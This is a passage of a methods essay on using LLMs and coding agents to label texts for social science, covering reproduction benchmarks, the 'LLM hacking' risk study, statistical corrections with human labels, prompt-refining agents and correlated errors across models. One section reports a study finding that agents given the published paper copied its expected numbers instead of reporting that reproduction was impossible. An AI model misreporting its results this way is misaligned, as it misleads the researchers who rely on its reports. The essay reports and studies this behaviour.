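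Claude Code did the rest of the work. It found and downloaded the original materials, organised the project and wrote scripts that sent the speeches to gpt-4o-mini in 39 batches. It also designed the labelling prompt, according to Personal Learnings' *Scott's Mixtape*, a guide to Cunningham's posts. The prompt listed loaded words such as "flood" and "invasion", which might have led gpt-4o-mini to match keywords instead of reading for meaning.

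Before paying for the labels, Cunningham ran an audit he calls "Referee 2", in which Claude acts as a hostile reviewer. Claude raised the concern about the prompt and pointed out that the plan lacked Cohen's kappa. It also found a bug that would have counted the label "NOT PRO-IMMIGRATION" as pro-immigration, because the script only searched for "PRO". Lee and colleagues found silent errors of this kind only by reading the code.

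In *Claude Code 15*, Cunningham reported that gpt-4o-mini agreed with the original classifier on 69% of segments. The labelling took 2.6 hours and cost $10.99. In most disagreements, the LLM chose neutral. It relabelled 33% of the "pro" segments and 44% of the "anti" segments as neutral, and only about 4% switched between "pro" and "anti". The main finding, that Democrats and Republicans have diverged sharply on immigration since the 1970s, still held.

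The headline finding survived partly because errors on the two sides can cancel out. Suppose a party makes 40 speeches for immigration and 30 against, a net tone of +10. Moving 33% of the first group and 44% of the second to neutral removes about 13 speeches from each, so the net tone is still +10. But a party with 20 for and 60 against would go from −40 to about −20. (These sums ignore speeches that switched sides and neutral speeches that were relabelled as for or against.) The direction holds in both cases, but the second party now looks half as hostile, so two methods can agree on the headline finding and still measure different amounts of hostility.

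The 69% figure also does not show which method was right, because it compares one machine with another. The human annotators behind the original classifier had agreed only moderately, with an alpha of 0.48. In March, Cunningham (2026) wrote in *Explainer of Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan's 2026 Econometrics of LLM Paper* that in a project like his, people should label a small random sample and the researcher should use it to correct the LLM's labels. Even highly accurate labels need this correction, because the errors may be related to whatever the researcher is comparing, such as parties or decades.

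Two later discoveries also show the limits of choosing carefully at the start. A reader noticed that Cunningham had run Referee 2 in the same session as the work, although his own protocol called for a separate one. And when he asked gpt-4o-mini to score speeches on a continuous scale from −100 to +100, all 285,376 scores were one of nine multiples of 25, which he could learn only by looking at them.

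### When the original materials fix the method

Agents have a much better record when someone else has decided how to do the analysis. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, gave two agents the data and code from 54 published papers and set them 221 tasks. Each agent attempted each task three times with no human help. A paper counted as reproduced only if the agent got every task from it right.

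| Agent | Tasks correct | Papers fully reproduced | Tasks with no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Claude Opus 4.6) | 93.4% | 78.0% | 0% |
| Codex (GPT-5.3-Codex) | 62.1% | 35.8% | 17.8% |

The main difficulty was getting old code to run. It often relied on missing software packages or on folders on the original researcher's computer, and Claude Code fixed these problems every time. To make the test fair to the agents, Alizadeh and colleagues had included only results that were identical in three manual runs, plus ten tasks that were impossible because data or code was missing. The figures therefore measure how well agents carry out a working analysis, not whether they would have chosen a good one. They are only loosely comparable with Lee and colleagues' runs, because the models were about a year newer and the tasks were more settled.

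When given only the data and code for the ten impossible tasks, both agents correctly reported every time that they could not reproduce the finding. When they also received the published paper, Claude Code's accuracy fell to 63.3% and Codex's to 90%. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the agents tended to take the expected number from the paper instead of reporting the failure. Unlike the count for Anthony Fauci, that number came from a real analysis, but not one the agent had carried out.

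Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) gave agents less information. The agents received a description of the methods and had to write the code themselves. Most errors arose because the papers had not fully described their methods, and fewer because an agent misunderstood or ignored the description. For example, if a paper does not state which responses its researchers excluded, the agent has to choose a rule, even though nobody meant to leave that decision to it.

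## Replication studies: how the choice of model and prompt changes findings

Labelling errors can shrink a real difference between two newspapers or create one that does not exist. Which of these happens depends on two rates. Sensitivity is the share of hostile articles that an annotator labels as hostile, and specificity is the share of all other articles that it labels as not hostile. The rate of hostile articles that a researcher sees is then:

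apparent rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Suppose each newspaper supplied 1,000 of the 2,000 articles.

| | True rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Apparent rate | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even errors, first paper | 30% | 80% | 90% | 24% + 7% = 31% | 87% |
| Even errors, second paper | 40% | 80% | 90% | 32% + 6% = 38% | 86% |
| Uneven errors, first paper | 30% | 80% | 90% | 24% + 7% = 31% | 87% |
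| Uneven errors, second paper | 30% | 80% | 80% | 24% + 14% = 38% | 80% |

If the annotator makes errors at the same rates for both newspapers, a true gap of ten points shrinks to seven. But if it wrongly labels more articles as hostile in the second newspaper, perhaps because that newspaper quotes anti-immigration politicians more often, a seven-point gap appears between two equally hostile newspapers. The p-value is about 0.001 in both cases, and labelling more articles would only make the false difference look more certain.

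Overall accuracy, the share of all labels that are correct, is similar in the two situations, at 86.5% with even errors and 83.5% with uneven ones. A researcher who checked a mixed sample from both newspapers would probably be satisfied with either figure. To find the problem, the researcher would have to calculate error rates for each newspaper separately.

Accuracy, like raw agreement, overstates how well an annotator performs when the label is rare. In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, Pangakis and Wolken (2024) had GPT-4 repeat 27 annotation tasks from published studies. Its median accuracy was 85%, but in nine of the tasks it missed more than half of the true cases, was wrong about more than half of the cases it flagged, or both. If 100 of 1,000 articles are hostile, an annotator that finds 60 of them and wrongly flags 110 others is 85% accurate, though almost two-thirds of its "hostile"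 labels are wrong.

Standard statistical methods can mislead even when labels are highly accurate. A 95% confidence interval is a range that should contain the true value in 95% of studies. In a simulation in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023), the labels were 90% accurate, but the intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time.

### How often the conclusion changes

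*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often labelling errors overturn a conclusion. The researchers collected 37 annotation tasks from published social science and had 18 models label the texts with five to seven prompts per task, producing 13 million labels. They then drew up 2,361 hypotheses, each comparing two groups of texts, such as that Conservative manifestos in the UK contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones.

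The study tested each hypothesis twice, once with the human labels and once with an LLM's. It counted the conclusion from the LLM's labels as wrong if only one of the two tests was significant at 0.05, or if both were significant but in opposite directions.

"LLM hacking" is their name for a wrong conclusion that results from the choice of configuration, whether by accident or on purpose. They define three terms:

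- The configuration space is the set of all reasonable configurations for a task.
- Risk is the probability that a configuration picked at random from that space leads to a wrong conclusion.
- Feasibility is whether at least one configuration in the space leads to a particular wrong conclusion.

| Labels from | False positives | Missed differences | Wrong direction | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
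| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 29% | 37% | 7% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random guessing | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The overall risk is half the sum of the three error rates, which gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a difference in the human labels. Under that weighting, the best models lead to wrong conclusions for about 31% of hypotheses, and small models for half. Labels from the smallest models were hardly better than random labels. Random labels rarely produce a false positive because they contain no pattern to find.

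Even when GPT-4o correctly identified a difference and its direction, its estimate of how large the difference was was off by about 41% on average. Only 2.7% of these estimates were within 10% of the size found with human labels.

Feasibility was much higher than risk. When the human labels showed no significant difference, at least one configuration produced a significant difference for 94.4% of hypotheses. When the human labels did show one, at least one configuration missed it in 98.1% of cases, and at least one reversed it in 68.3%. Even with only the seven best models, at least one configuration produced a false positive for 69.7% of hypotheses.

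These figures partly reflect the number of attempts. Each task had between 90 and 126 combinations of model and prompt. If 100 tests were independent and each had a 5% false positive rate, the chance of at least one false positive would be more than 99%. The configurations were not independent, since they all labelled the same texts, but the comparison shows why feasibility is a poor guide to the risk of error when a researcher picks one configuration and keeps to it. Feasibility matters a great deal for anyone who tries many configurations and reports one, including agents that search for significant results.

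Neither risk nor feasibility describes how an agent would choose a configuration. Baumann and colleagues gave every configuration equal weight, and in ordinary studies people make the choice. An agent might do better than a random pick, for instance by testing several prompts against reference labels, or worse, by settling for a keyword list. Baumann and colleagues also kept the categories, the unit of text and the exclusions fixed. Their results therefore show how much the choice of model and prompt can change findings, but that choice is only part of what people delegate when they let an agent choose the method.

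### Why a better prompt is not enough

Baumann and colleagues also examined which factors predict a wrong conclusion. Their statistical model explained about 15% of the variation. Of that explained variation, 57% came from whether the original analysis had found a significant difference, 21% from the task, 10% from the distance from the significance threshold, and 8% from label quality, measured by F1. The prompt's level of detail and whether it included examples together contributed only about 0.1%.

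The 0.1% describes the average effect of two general features of prompts, so it is compatible with the finding that rewording prompts helps to produce almost any result. Adding an example might move one study's p-value from 0.06 to 0.04 and another's from 0.04 to 0.06, and such changes cancel out across thousands of hypotheses. A good prompt can also raise F1, and that benefit would count as an effect of F1 in the statistical model. The result is therefore good evidence that no general style of prompt protects a study, but poor evidence that the wording of a particular prompt does not matter.

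A study of common advice on annotation supports this reading. McLaren, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Magic Words or Methodical Work?*, tested six models that anyone can download and run, on four political science tasks. One task reused the economic news data of Barberá and colleagues. They fixed the codebooks in advance and kept the hardware and prompt templates the same. A different model came first on each task:

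| Task | Best model |
|---|---|
| How far speakers in EU council meetings approve of a proposal | Llama 3.1 |
| How distant climate change seems in European Parliament speeches | Qwen 3 |
| Whether news about the US economy is positive or negative | DeepSeek R1 |
| Policy topic of New Zealand parliamentary speeches | GPT OSS |

Telling the model it was an expert political scientist, or asking it to reason step by step, helped in some cases and hurt in others. The effect of each choice depended mostly on the other choices and on the task.

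McLaren and colleagues also cast doubt on the advice from Baumann and colleagues to use the largest available model. GPT OSS, with 20 billion parameters, tied for the best average score and beat models more than three times its size. In the DeepSeek R1 family, the 8-billion-parameter model did best and the 70-billion-parameter model did worse. Baumann and colleagues found larger models safer on average, so their advice is a reasonable default, but it cannot replace a test on the task at hand. McLaren and colleagues measured agreement with human labels, not whether conclusions changed.

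Two other replications did look at conclusions. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reanalysed a randomised trial of lessons meant to improve students' argumentative writing, using outcome labels from several LLMs. The estimated benefit was significant with every model's labels, but its size varied substantially between models. A model's correlation with the human labels did not reliably predict the size or direction of the error in the estimate.

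*Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) compared LLMs with trained classifiers on data from several published studies. In one study, an effect changed sign, and the trained classifier came closer than the LLMs to the result from human labels. In another, the best LLM came close to that result, while the classifier RoBERTa overstated the effect. In a third, the choice of model hardly mattered because the models made similar errors.

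Errors can also be uneven in ways a researcher would not think to check. In *Large Language Models Struggle with Ethnographic Text Annotation*, Goodall, Shilton and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to label 121 features of rituals, such as dancing or signs of distress, in 567 descriptions drawn from 73 cultures. On 115 of the features, the models' average F1 ranged from 0.12 to 0.41. The weakest models were very small, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached only 0.39. The models made more errors on longer texts and on texts about Oceania. A researcher who used these labels to compare rituals between regions could therefore find a false difference like the one between the two newspapers. The same could happen if one newspaper ran longer articles.

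The scores call for some caution because a single expert labelled nearly all of the 115 features, and nobody knows how well a second expert would have done on them.

### Have better models solved the problem?

The newest models in the study by Baumann and colleagues date from 2025, and GPT-4o is older. Developers have since replaced them with much more capable ones. Risk fell as models improved, so a risk of 31% is probably too high for the best current models.

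The risk of unreliable conclusions is unlikely to have fallen to zero. Moving from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters lowered Llama's risk by only five percentage points. Some tasks had excellent labels but unreliable conclusions, including one with an F1 score of 0.93 and a risk of 50%. False positive rates approached 70% when the human labels gave a p-value close to 0.05, because changing a few labels is enough to move such a result across the significance threshold.

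That last figure also shows a weakness in how Baumann and colleagues counted errors. If human labels give a p-value of 0.049 and an LLM's labels give 0.051, they count the LLM's result as a wrong conclusion, though the two analyses are practically identical. A second team of careful people would sometimes end up on the other side of 0.05 too. Baumann and colleagues compared the models with random labels and random conclusions but not with a second human team, so we can't easily judge how much of the 31% is specific to LLMs. They did find that errors remained common when p-values were far from 0.05, so borderline cases cannot explain all of them.

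### Correcting the estimate with human labels

A researcher can get a trustworthy estimate from imperfect labels. The correction that Cunningham recommended uses a small random sample of human labels to measure how far off the LLM's total is.

In the example with uneven errors, the LLM labels 380 of the second newspaper's 1,000 articles as hostile. A person then labels a random sample of 100 of the 1,000 articles. On average, the person will find 6 hostile articles that the LLM missed and 14 false alarms, so the LLM's count for the sample is 8 too high. The sample is a tenth of the articles, so the full count is about 80 too high, and the corrected figure is 300, or 30%. For the first newspaper, the same procedure finds 6 misses and 7 false alarms, which lowers the count from 310 to 300 and removes the false difference between the two newspapers.

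Design-based supervised learning (DSL), which Egami and colleagues introduced, turns this idea into a method that works for regressions as well as simple rates:

1. Draw a random sample of texts for people to label. Every text must have a known chance of selection that is above zero.
2. Train a model on the sample to predict the human label from the LLM's label and other facts about the text. The texts are split into groups, and the predictions for each group come from a model trained on the others, so a text's own human label never influences its prediction.
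3. Give each text a corrected value. For texts outside the sample, this is just the prediction. For those in the sample, it is: prediction + (human label − prediction) / chance of selection.
4. Run the analysis on the corrected values.

Some corrected values fall far outside the labels' range of 0 to 1. For example, if the LLM labels an article 1 (hostile), a person labels it 0, and it had a 0.1 chance of being selected for checking, its corrected value is 1 + (0 − 1) / 0.1 = −9. This article also represents nine similar ones that nobody checked. Those nine still count as 1 each, so the ten values add up to 0. In large samples, the corrected estimate is right on average, however bad the LLM's labels are.

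Egami and colleagues tested the correction with 100 human labels on datasets that an LLM had already labelled. In a misinformation task, the LLM was 78% accurate, but 95% confidence intervals based on its labels alone contained the true rate less than 1% of the time. With the correction, the intervals contained the true rate 96% of the time.

The guarantee depends on how the articles are sampled. If a person reads the first 100 in the folder, or 100 that an agent picked as interesting, nobody knows each article's chance of being selected, and the correction can fail.

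*Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues, 2024) presents confidence-driven inference, which directs human labelling to the texts the LLM is most likely to have mislabelled. The LLM labels every text and reports its confidence in each label. As the human labels come in, a second model learns to predict the LLM's errors from its confidence, and texts with larger predicted errors get a higher chance of selection. To correct for this uneven sampling, a selected text counts twice if it had a 50% chance of selection and twenty times if it had a 5% chance. A tuning parameter between 0 and 1 sets how much weight the LLM's labels get, and at 0 the method ignores them.

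Gligorić and colleagues tested this on politeness, stance and political bias, and it needed at least 25% fewer human labels for the same precision. In their stance data, using uncorrected labels also reversed a finding. They asked whether headlines with words such as "expert" or "proven" were more likely to treat global warming as a serious concern. These headlines were less likely to do so according to the human labels but more likely according to GPT-4o's, even though GPT-4o agreed with people more on this task (a kappa of 0.57) than on the other two.

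### What the correction costs

The price of a correction is that it misses more real differences. A corrected estimate is less certain than the uncorrected one appears to be, because it depends heavily on a small human sample. Standard formulas give the following chances of a significant result in the newspaper example if people label 100 articles from each paper:

| Labels | True gap of ten points, even errors | No true gap, uneven errors |
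|---|---|---|
| 2,000 LLM labels, uncorrected | 91% | 91% |
| 200 human labels only | 32% | 5% |
| 2,000 LLM labels, corrected with the 200 human labels | 46% | 5% |

Analyses using the uncorrected labels detect the false gap exactly as often as the real one, because both appear as 31% against 38%, so their apparent statistical power is misleading. Correction removes the excess false positives, but the real gap then goes undetected more than half of the time.

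Baumann and colleagues found the same trade-off in real data. Mixing human and LLM labels without correction gave false positives in 30–38% of cases. Using only 100 human labels cut this to about 10%, and confidence-driven inference cut it to the intended 5%. But the two correction methods raised the rate of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points compared with the uncorrected mix. This increase overstates the loss, because some of the mix's apparent ability to detect differences came from the same overconfidence that produced its false positives.

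More surprisingly, they found that 1,000 human labels alone, with an overall risk of about 20%, beat every method that used an LLM on average. In the newspaper example, however, the correction does better than human labels alone, and Gligorić and colleagues found the same in all five of their estimates. One possible reason for the conflict is that poor LLM labels can add noise to a correction. When Gligorić and colleagues sampled at random and trusted the LLM's labels fully, the two politeness estimates were less precise than with human labels alone.

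*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) compared DSL with a close relative, prediction-powered inference, and found that DSL's performance varied with the dataset. No obvious property of the data, including how well the LLM agreed with experts, predicted when DSL would behave oddly. A researcher can therefore be fairly confident that a correction will prevent false findings, but much less confident that it will be worth the effort compared with analysing the human labels alone. A correction helps most when the LLM is accurate and human labels are scarce.

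### Whose labels count as the truth?

All of these comparisons and corrections treat human labels as correct. Nakamura and colleagues object that when an LLM and a person disagree, the LLM may be wrong, the person may be wrong, or the text may allow both readings.

Their evidence is that LLMs and people struggle with the same texts. They took each of the three human annotators in turn and sorted the texts by whether the other two had agreed. In the seven tasks with higher human agreement, the LLMs matched the remaining person on about 89% of texts where the other two agreed, but on 66% where they disagreed. The models also disagreed with one another far more often on the texts people disagreed on. Some of what Baumann and colleagues count as LLM error could therefore be ambiguity in the texts.

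Baumann and colleagues had partly anticipated this by removing texts that several people had labelled differently. The LLMs still changed many conclusions on the remaining texts, which makes ambiguity a less convincing explanation for their results. However, more than a dozen of their tasks had only one label per text, so contested texts could not be identified. For a few of these tasks, the label came from an objective record instead of a reader. Removing contested texts may also explain why they found no link between human agreement and risk, since it left many tasks with perfect agreement. Goodall and colleagues kept contested texts for six features that two people had labelled, and the features that people found harder were generally harder for the models too.

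LLMs can agree with people about as well as people agree with each other, as Nakamura and colleagues found, and still produce different estimates of how common a category is. Suppose 30 of 100 articles are hostile. One annotator misses 12 of them and labels no others hostile, while another finds all 30 but wrongly labels 12 others hostile. Both label 88 articles correctly, but the first reports a rate of 18% and the second 42%. Goodall and colleagues saw a similar pattern, in which people tended to overlook features of a ritual while most of the models tended to report features that were absent.

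One answer to the objection is to claim less for the human labels. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, define the true label of a subjective text as the one an agreed procedure would assign. In their version of the correction, ordinary annotators label a random sample and an expert reviews a random part of it. The expert's decisions correct the annotators' labels, which then correct the machine's. In their experiments, this method was 10–17% more accurate than using the expert's labels alone, as long as the annotators' labels were informative.

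This makes the estimate match the labelling procedure, whatever that procedure is. If an agent wrote the codebook and people labelled the sample by following it, the corrected estimate would accurately measure hostility as the agent defined it.

Another approach does without human labels. Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, combine three or more imperfect annotators, such as different LLMs, and estimate each one's error rates from their pattern of agreement. A simple majority vote, by contrast, treats the winning label as free of error. The method assumes that the annotators' errors are unrelated after accounting for the true label and measurable features of the text, such as its difficulty. It can therefore handle articles that are hard for every model if the researcher can measure what makes them hard, but it cannot detect a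 misreading that all the models share for an unmeasured reason, such as a tendency to label any article that quotes a critic as hostile. Egami and Shin offer tests of the assumption and present the method as a complement to human labels.

Nakamura and colleagues prefer to leave ambiguous texts unresolved and report a range. If 250 of a newspaper's 1,000 articles are clearly hostile and another 100 could go either way, its rate of hostile articles is between 25% and 35%. If the other newspaper has 330 clearly hostile articles and 100 ambiguous ones, its rate is between 33% and 43%. The ranges overlap, so readers cannot tell from the labels which newspaper is more hostile until someone decides how the codebook should treat the ambiguous articles.

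## Controlled trials: agents that write, refine and combine labels

Lee and colleagues' agent did worst when nobody had told it what "bias" or "priorities" meant. Other researchers have tested agents under more favourable conditions, with categories that people had already defined and reference labels to score the results. These trials are the strongest evidence for letting agents make some annotation decisions.

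### Agents that rewrite the prompt

Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026), in *From Tool to Teammate*, had coding agents improve the prompt of an LLM annotator. Their data were 659 sessions in which students on a university mathematics course used a tutoring chatbot that gave hints instead of answers. Two research assistants labelled 80 of the sessions, and a PhD student settled their disagreements with them. Each session received three labels:

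- Intent: whether the student mainly wanted the answer, wanted to understand, or neither.
- Topic: whether the question was about a concept or a procedure.
- Follow-up: whether the student engaged with the chatbot's guidance, escalated by asking for more direct help, or switched to something unrelated.

The refinement works in rounds:

1. The LLM annotator labels the 80 sessions with the current prompt.
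2. The agent calculates kappa against the reference labels. If kappa has stopped improving for two rounds, the process ends.
3. The agent studies the mismatches and proposes changes to the prompt, with reasons.
4. A researcher reviews the proposals, and the approved ones go into the next prompt.

At the end, the researchers keep whichever version had the highest kappa.

In the main experiment, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini each started from a minimal prompt and worked separately for about ten rounds, at a cost of $7–8 each. Kappa rose from about 0.70 to 0.93 for Codex and Gemini and to 0.91 for Claude Code. Kappa between the research assistants had been 0.89, so the agents appeared to have done better than people.

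Most of that improvement came from overfitting, which means a prompt's rules fit quirks of the sessions used to write it. One rule from the project counts "I don't know, can you just explain it?" as escalation because of the word "just". A rule that narrow may label one session correctly but mislabel others. To measure this, Chen and colleagues split the 80 sessions into four groups of 20. The agents developed a prompt on three groups, tested it on the fourth, and repeated this until each group had served as the test.

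| Agent | Kappa on the 80 development sessions | Average kappa on held-out sessions | Range across the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.61–0.88 |
| Claude Code | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.66–0.84 |
| Gemini | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.63–0.88 |

The best agent scored 0.78 on held-out data, 0.11 below the research assistants' agreement of 0.89 on the same measure, which combines all three labels. Chen and colleagues write that the agent's result matches human agreement, but 0.78 is the assistants' agreement on intent alone. The gains over the starting prompt, between 0.02 and 0.08, are small compared with the differences between groups of sessions.

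The starting prompt also matters. In an earlier experiment, a prompt containing the codebook's definitions scored 0.77 before any refinement and 0.78 after Claude Code had worked through 21 versions. An agent that starts with a minimal prompt therefore reaches roughly the score that a good codebook gives without refinement. That is useful for a few dollars, but it is weak evidence that agents improve on careful definitions.

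Extra rounds can make the results worse. Codex's score fell from 0.93 to 0.91 when the researchers let it continue past its best version. In another run, it shortened the prompt to save money, and the output became so disordered that the script could read only 7 of the 80 sessions. One round earlier, the script had read only 39, yet kappa was 0.86. A score that high suggests that the calculation ignored the unreadable sessions, which made up more than half of the data.

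In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give better evidence of improvement. They had six LLMs apply an early codebook for tutoring transcripts to 6,595 utterances. Experts then labelled some of the cases on which the LLMs disagreed most and explained their reasoning, and an LLM rewrote the codebook accordingly. LLMs matched expert labels 64.9% of the time with the new codebook, against 57.8% with one that two experts had spent six months developing. The comparison tests how well LLMs follow each codebook, so human coders might still do better with the six-month version.

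He and colleagues also tried two methods that revise prompts automatically, without reference labels. Both did worse than the unrevised early codebook. The LLMs were good at finding the difficult cases, but they needed the experts to settle them.

### Discovering a rule or changing the measure

Two episodes from Chen and colleagues' first experiment show what can happen when an agent edits definitions. In the first, Claude Code found that the LLM annotator was treating requests such as "prove this" as answer-seeking. It added a rule that requests containing "prove" or "show that" count as help-seeking, because a proof requires understanding. The researcher who reviewed this plausible argument evidently accepted it. The LLM annotator then labelled "prove 2+2=4 for me" as help-seeking, and overall kappa fell from 0.77 to 0.71. Comparison with the reference labels thus revealed a mistake that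 the reviewer had missed.

The second episode went better. Under the original prompt, frustration and requests for more help counted as escalation, so the LLM annotator often put "I don't know" in that category. The research assistants had consistently labelled such remarks as engagement, though no written rule required it. The researchers examined the assistants' reasoning and concluded that admitting confusion is a first step towards learning. The agent rewrote the rule so that confusion counts as engagement unless the student also demands an answer, and kappa for follow-up rose from 0.64 to 0.73.

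Here the agent does seem to have discovered a rule that people were already using. The assistants had labelled the sessions before the agent saw them, and the researchers could explain the pattern. All three agents in the main experiment later reached similar rules, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that the patterns are genuine. This agreement adds little evidence, because the agents all learned from the same 80 sessions and would have converged on any misreading the assistants shared.

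Kappa can rise because an agent has found the definition the annotators were using or because it has changed what the labels measure. Suppose an agent adds the rule from the earlier example, that an article quoting only critics of immigration is hostile, because the annotators' labels fit it. If the annotators believe this, the agent has written down their definition. But if they were tired and used the quotations as a shortcut, the agent has turned that shortcut into a definition and will apply it to all 2,000 articles. Kappa rises equally in both cases, so the researcher has to ask the annotators for their reasons and read the articles whose labels the rule would change.

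### Combining labels without reference labels

Like Egami and Shin, some researchers try to do without reference labels by comparing several models. In *Label Curation Using Agentic AI*, Ghosh, Divaaniaazar and colleagues (2026) present AURA, which collects labels from several models and estimates which to trust. Despite the paper's title, AURA is a workflow rather than an agent under Anthropic's distinction, because code sends every item to every model.

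AURA has to estimate both the true labels and the reliability of each model, and each estimate depends on the other. It uses expectation-maximisation, which starts with a guess about reliability and then improves each estimate in turn. Dawid and Skene published the underlying statistical model for human annotators in 1979.

Suppose models A, B and C label 100 articles as hostile or not. They all agree on 60, C alone differs on 30, and B alone differs on 10. A simplified version of the method works like this:

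1. Assume that each model is right 80% of the time and that both labels are equally common.
2. Estimate the true labels (the expectation step). Take an article that A and B call hostile and C does not. If it is hostile, the chance of those votes is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128. If it is not, the chance is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032. The probability that it is hostile is therefore 0.128 / (0.128 + 0.032) = 0.80.
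3. Estimate each model's reliability (the maximisation step) by averaging the probabilities that its labels are right. For C this gives (60 × 0.985 + 30 × 0.20 + 10 × 0.80) / 100 = 0.73. A gets 0.91 and B gets 0.85.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new figures until they settle.

| Votes | Articles | Probability that the majority is right, first round | Second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 60 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
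| C alone differs | 30 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| B alone differs | 10 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

The method learns to give C's objections less weight than B's. If it runs to the end, it rates A at 100%, B at 90% and C at 70%. A scores 100% because the other two never outvoted it, but it may still have been wrong. The full version also keeps separate error rates for each category and updates its estimate of how common each category is.

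Ghosh and colleagues tested AURA on images and videos, using existing reference labels only to score the results.

| Items | Majority vote | AURA | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos of human actions | 92.4% | 93.8% | 93.6% |
| Everyday images | 78.6% | 83.1% | 81.4% |
| Food photographs | 76.9% | 82.7% | 90.8% |
| Bird photographs | 85.8% | 91.5% | 87.6% |

AURA beat a majority vote every time, and its advantage was much larger when most of the models were poor. In the paper's own figures for food photographs, however, one model alone was eight points better than the combination, which contradicts the paper's claim that AURA was more accurate than any individual model. AURA did rank that model first, so a user could have guessed which one to keep.

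### When models share their mistakes

Step 2 multiplies the models' probabilities, which is valid only if their errors are independent once the true label is known. Suppose instead that A labels 80 of 100 articles correctly, while B and C are versions of the same model that always agree and label 70 correctly. If A's errors are unrelated to theirs, all three agree on about 62 articles and A disagrees with B and C on the other 38. Expectation-maximisation then estimates that B and C are 100% accurate and A is 62% accurate. It therefore adopts B and C's labels, which are 70% accurate, even though A's are 80% accurate.

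Real models share many errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If k models' errors have an average correlation of ρ, their votes are worth this many independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2

All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items in the main test, and 9.1% of those unanimous labels were wrong. If the models' errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong. Expectation-maximisation scored 70.7%, slightly below the 72.0% for a simple majority vote, though it did slightly better in another test. The items in the main test came from a collection with 100 human labels each, and Kohli deliberately included many that people had disagreed on. Some of the "errors" may therefore be reasonable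 readings, but the models still tended to choose the same reading.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models are wrong together, where p₁ and p₂ are their error rates:

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models have error rates of 10% and 5% and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.5% of items. At the correlation that Kohli measured, both are wrong on about 3%, and the maximum possible is 5%. A researcher who checks only the items on which the models disagree will miss all of these errors.

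Choosing models from different developers is a less effective remedy than one would expect. When Gorbett and colleagues read models' judgements from their internal activity, pairs from different families had less correlated errors than pairs from the same family, but accepted nearly as many of the same false claims. Using more capable models may not help, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models' errors were more correlated. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a question wrong on a test of Colombian law chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

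Statisticians can allow for shared errors by modelling the dependence between annotators. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) does this and improves on the classical methods in three tasks, including labelling toxic text. But, as with Egami and Shin's method, a misreading that every model shares can still go undetected.

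### What discussion among agents adds

Unlike voting, discussion lets models see one another's answers, so one agent can point out something that another missed. *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation*, by Parfenova, Denzler and Pfeffer (2025), covers 7,500 simulated discussions in which two, three or five models wrote short thematic labels for online comments, with no fixed list of categories. Over one to five rounds, each model read summaries of what the others had written and revised its own label.

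The labels became more alike, and the models wrote more assertively, using more words such as "clearly" and fewer such as "perhaps". Converging sometimes improved the labels. One group of models started with several overlapping suggestions and settled on "Challenging Sexist Stereotypes in Media", which kept their shared meaning. Another group started with distinct ideas, including "Criticizing Enabling Culture" and "Misguided Compassion", and every model ended with "Exasperated Urban Compassion Fatigue & Policy Critique". Parfenova and colleagues consider this final label less nuanced than the ones it replaced.

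The study had no reference labels, so it cannot show whether discussion made the labels more accurate. It shows that agreement after a discussion is poor evidence of reliability, because the models can reach it by copying each other. A researcher who wants to report kappa for several agents should record each agent's labels before the discussion starts.

In *Beyond Manual Media Coding*, Doropoulos, Karapalidou and colleagues (2025) had reference labels for 200 news articles about US tariffs, based on a codebook with 26 questions and 122 possible codes. A single model, Llama 4 Maverick, answered the whole codebook with an average F1 of 0.757. The researchers then used the same model to build a team of agents, with a coordinator, specialists in media, politics and economics, and a reviewer that combined their answers. The team scored 0.805.

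Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a stronger model working alone, scored 0.822. The team cost far less, at $1.12 for all the articles against $16.21, so it may be sensible on a small budget. But the trial doesn't show that discussion caused the improvement. Each specialist also had fewer questions, and the team used about 37% more text than the single model. The reference labels came from one analyst, and two reviewers checked only 32 of them. They found 30 acceptable, which is compatible with a true error rate from about 1% to 21%.

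*MADIAVE* (2025) makes a fairer comparison on a different task, inferring product features that a listing does not state. With ten model calls for each approach, a debate between two agents was right 87.9% of the time and a majority vote 86.7%. A single answer was right 85.7% of the time. Discussion seems to improve accuracy a little, but choosing a better model can improve it more.

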